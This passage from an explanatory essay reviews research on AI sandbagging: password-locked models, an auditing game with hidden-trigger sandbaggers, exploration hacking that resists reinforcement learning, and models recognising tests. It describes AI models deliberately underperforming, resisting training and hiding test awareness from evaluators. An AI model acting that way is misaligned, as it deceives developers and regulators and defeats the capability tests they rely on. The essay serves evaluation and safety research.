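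On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. In a toy task, the method also worked on models locked from the start of training, but it took two to four times as much data as for models locked later.

Poor demonstrations worked less well, no matter how many the team used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens Anthropic's early-2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an older Claude model. Reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, recovered most of the hidden ability in programming. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model was so weak that it rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

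### The AI Security Institute's auditing game

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether investigators could tell which models were sandbagging. The AI Security Institute ran the study with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless a hidden trigger was present. The red team also gave some models harmless odd habits to confuse the investigators.

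The investigators, called the blue team, first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They then had 80 more hours in which they could also fine-tune the models. The table gives their confidence that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it did | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
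| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Did not sandbag | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Did not sandbag | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Did not sandbag | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Before fine-tuning, it was confident that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. It was also suspicious of Yew, which was just a copy of the honest comparison model with extra layers that did nothing. The rules required at least 90 per cent confidence to identify a sandbagger, so the team probably exaggerated some of its confidence figures.

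Removing the sandbagging was much easier than detecting it. Training on one correct demonstration of a task fully recovered the hidden performance of both sandbagging models on that task. The blue team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking tasks, but in a later analysis it raised Oak's score by about 35 points. The same method raised Baobab's score on difficult science questions by 10 points, so an improvement after training does not prove that a model was sandbagging.

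Oak also shows how a margin based on ordinary tests can fail. Training Oak on a reasoning task raised its reasoning score by 7 points but did not raise its hacking score. Its hidden trigger raised the hacking score by 13 points, so a 7-point margin would have been too small.

Training the models not to refuse requests did not recover any hidden performance, so a helpful-only model may still sandbag. Earlier studies had more success with this kind of training, but they often used training examples closer to the tests.

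Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers fine-tune models on the tasks being tested, without first trying to prove that the models are sandbagging. They caution that their artificial sandbaggers may be easier to fix than a model that underperforms without having been made to. But such a model might have to reason about when to underperform, which could make it easier to detect. The study had only one blue team and ten models, including five simpler ones from a practice round, so it can't provide reliable detection rates.

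### Methods from 2026

Reinforcement learning can fail if a model avoids the actions that training would reward. If a model succeeds in one attempt in 100,000 and training samples 10,000 attempts, there is about a 90 per cent chance that none will succeed, leaving nothing to reinforce. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform in this way on biosecurity and AI research tasks. The models resisted attempts to recover their abilities with reinforcement learning but still performed well on related tasks.

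Jang and colleagues trained models to resist further training by underperforming on purpose. Their results matter for worst-case tests such as OpenAI's on gpt-oss, because their biosecurity experiments simulated that setup. But fine-tuning on harmless examples quickly recovered the hidden abilities, and monitors that read the models' reasoning or actions could detect the underperformance. They also found that leading models can reason explicitly about such a strategy when they have enough information about their training, though reasoning about it is easier than carrying it out.

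Other researchers change a model's internal activity instead of training it. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports a method that sets part of this activity to the value it has when the model answers honestly. In eleven password-locked models, the method recovered 94 to 101 per cent of the difference between sandbagged and honest scores, about as much as fine-tuning. Although the team developed the adjustment on school science questions, it also revealed hidden knowledge about hazardous subjects.

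That is promising because testers may have no safe or correct demonstrations of a dangerous task. However, the right adjustment depended on whether prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had caused the sandbagging, which a tester may not know. The method also needs an honest example for reference. In November, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), which describes another internal method, still called fine-tuning on correct demonstrations a strong approach and the most widely adopted one.

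### When training removes underperformance

As Clymer argues, training can remove sandbagging only if the model also sandbags on the training examples and the training penalises it. Choosing the examples at random does not guarantee that the model will sandbag on them. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and randomly uses five for training and five for testing. If the model sandbags only on a task in the test set, training never penalises the sandbagging. The same problem arose with Oak when the blue team trained it on other tasks.

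Training a model on human demonstrations may fail to penalise underperformance, even if the model is worse than people overall, because the model may do better with its own methods than with human ones. On RE-Bench, for instance, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. Reinforcement learning doesn't require the model to imitate people, but someone still has to recognise a good result.

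Finally, the training must remove the underperformance it penalises. Clymer thinks this will often take few examples because "do not sandbag" is a simple rule, and results from the password-locked models support this. But training may not remove a rare behaviour that barely affects the overall score, and reinforcement learning can't reward successes that never occur. Clymer suggests that people propose strategies for the model to try, then check whether it follows them.

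A developer can test the whole procedure on models it has trained to sandbag. The test provides stronger evidence if the models underperform in several different ways, since nobody knows which would resemble a real case. The developer can only check whether the procedure recovers known abilities, so the procedure could still miss a skill that nobody has seen the model use.

### Evaluation awareness

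To sandbag only in tests, a model has to recognise when it is being tested. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* takes its title from this ability and explains that some models can use it to appear less dangerous in tests. But a model that recognises a test may still do its best.

Opus 4.6 mentioned less often than Opus 4.5 that it was being tested, but according to Mowshowitz, the AI Security Institute found it better at recognising tests when asked. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and found signs that Opus 4.6 very often recognised one contrived test of its behaviour without saying so. Suppressing the relevant internal patterns reduced these signs but left them fairly common. If suppression also left them fairly common on the biology questions, the unchanged scores on those questions are only weak evidence against sandbagging.

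According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. A model that recognises a test might underperform on instruction, to avoid behaving dishonestly, or to get deployed or be monitored less closely. Anthropic is making its tests more realistic, partly by basing them on real internal transcripts. It also plans to keep using evidence that doesn't depend on realistic tests, such as monitoring models after deployment.

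ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic therefore did not treat its doubts about testing as proof of a serious danger.

### From "cannot exclude" to a higher classification

Mahran's proof implies that behavioural tests alone can't completely rule out sandbagging by a capable model. If the remaining doubt were enough for a higher risk classification, every capable model would get one.

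A developer can instead estimate how much the possibility of sandbagging adds to the chance that a model is above the threshold. In the earlier example with invented costs, the developer should raise the classification when this chance exceeds about 4.8 per cent. Suppose it puts the chance at 3 per cent if the model is not sandbagging and 50 per cent if it is. If s is the probability of sandbagging, the overall chance is

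p = (1 − s) × 3% + s × 50%

At s = 1 per cent, p is about 3.5 per cent and the lower classification stands. At s = 5 per cent, p is about 5.4 per cent and the developer should raise the classification. The cut-off is about 3.7 per cent, so the decision depends on evidence about this particular model.

A transcript check like the one on Opus 4.6 may provide little of that evidence. A clean result lowers s from 1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent if the check would catch half of all sandbagging models, but only to about 0.9 per cent if it would catch a tenth.

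More specific evidence would include poor results on dangerous tasks alongside strong results on closely related harmless ones, or a score that rises when testers suppress signs of evaluation awareness. A large jump in score after training on one demonstration would also count, especially if the same training raises the scores of comparable models known to be honest much less. A model's written plans to underperform would be stronger evidence. Any of these could justify a higher classification while the developer investigates.

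If fine-tuning raises the score, the developer should use the higher score whether or not the model was sandbagging. The training may have taught the model something new, so the higher score could overstate what the model could do before. But if attackers could do the same training, the higher score is still the relevant one. The cause of the increase matters for the model's other tests, because one confirmed case of sandbagging would be a reason to distrust all its low scores.

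Opus 4.6 got worse on two weapons-related tasks without an adequate explanation. To check for sandbagging, Anthropic could have trained an earlier and a later version of the model on the same few correct answers, then tested both on different questions of the same kind. If the later version had improved far more, sandbagging would have become more plausible, though ordinary forgetting during training could have produced the same result.
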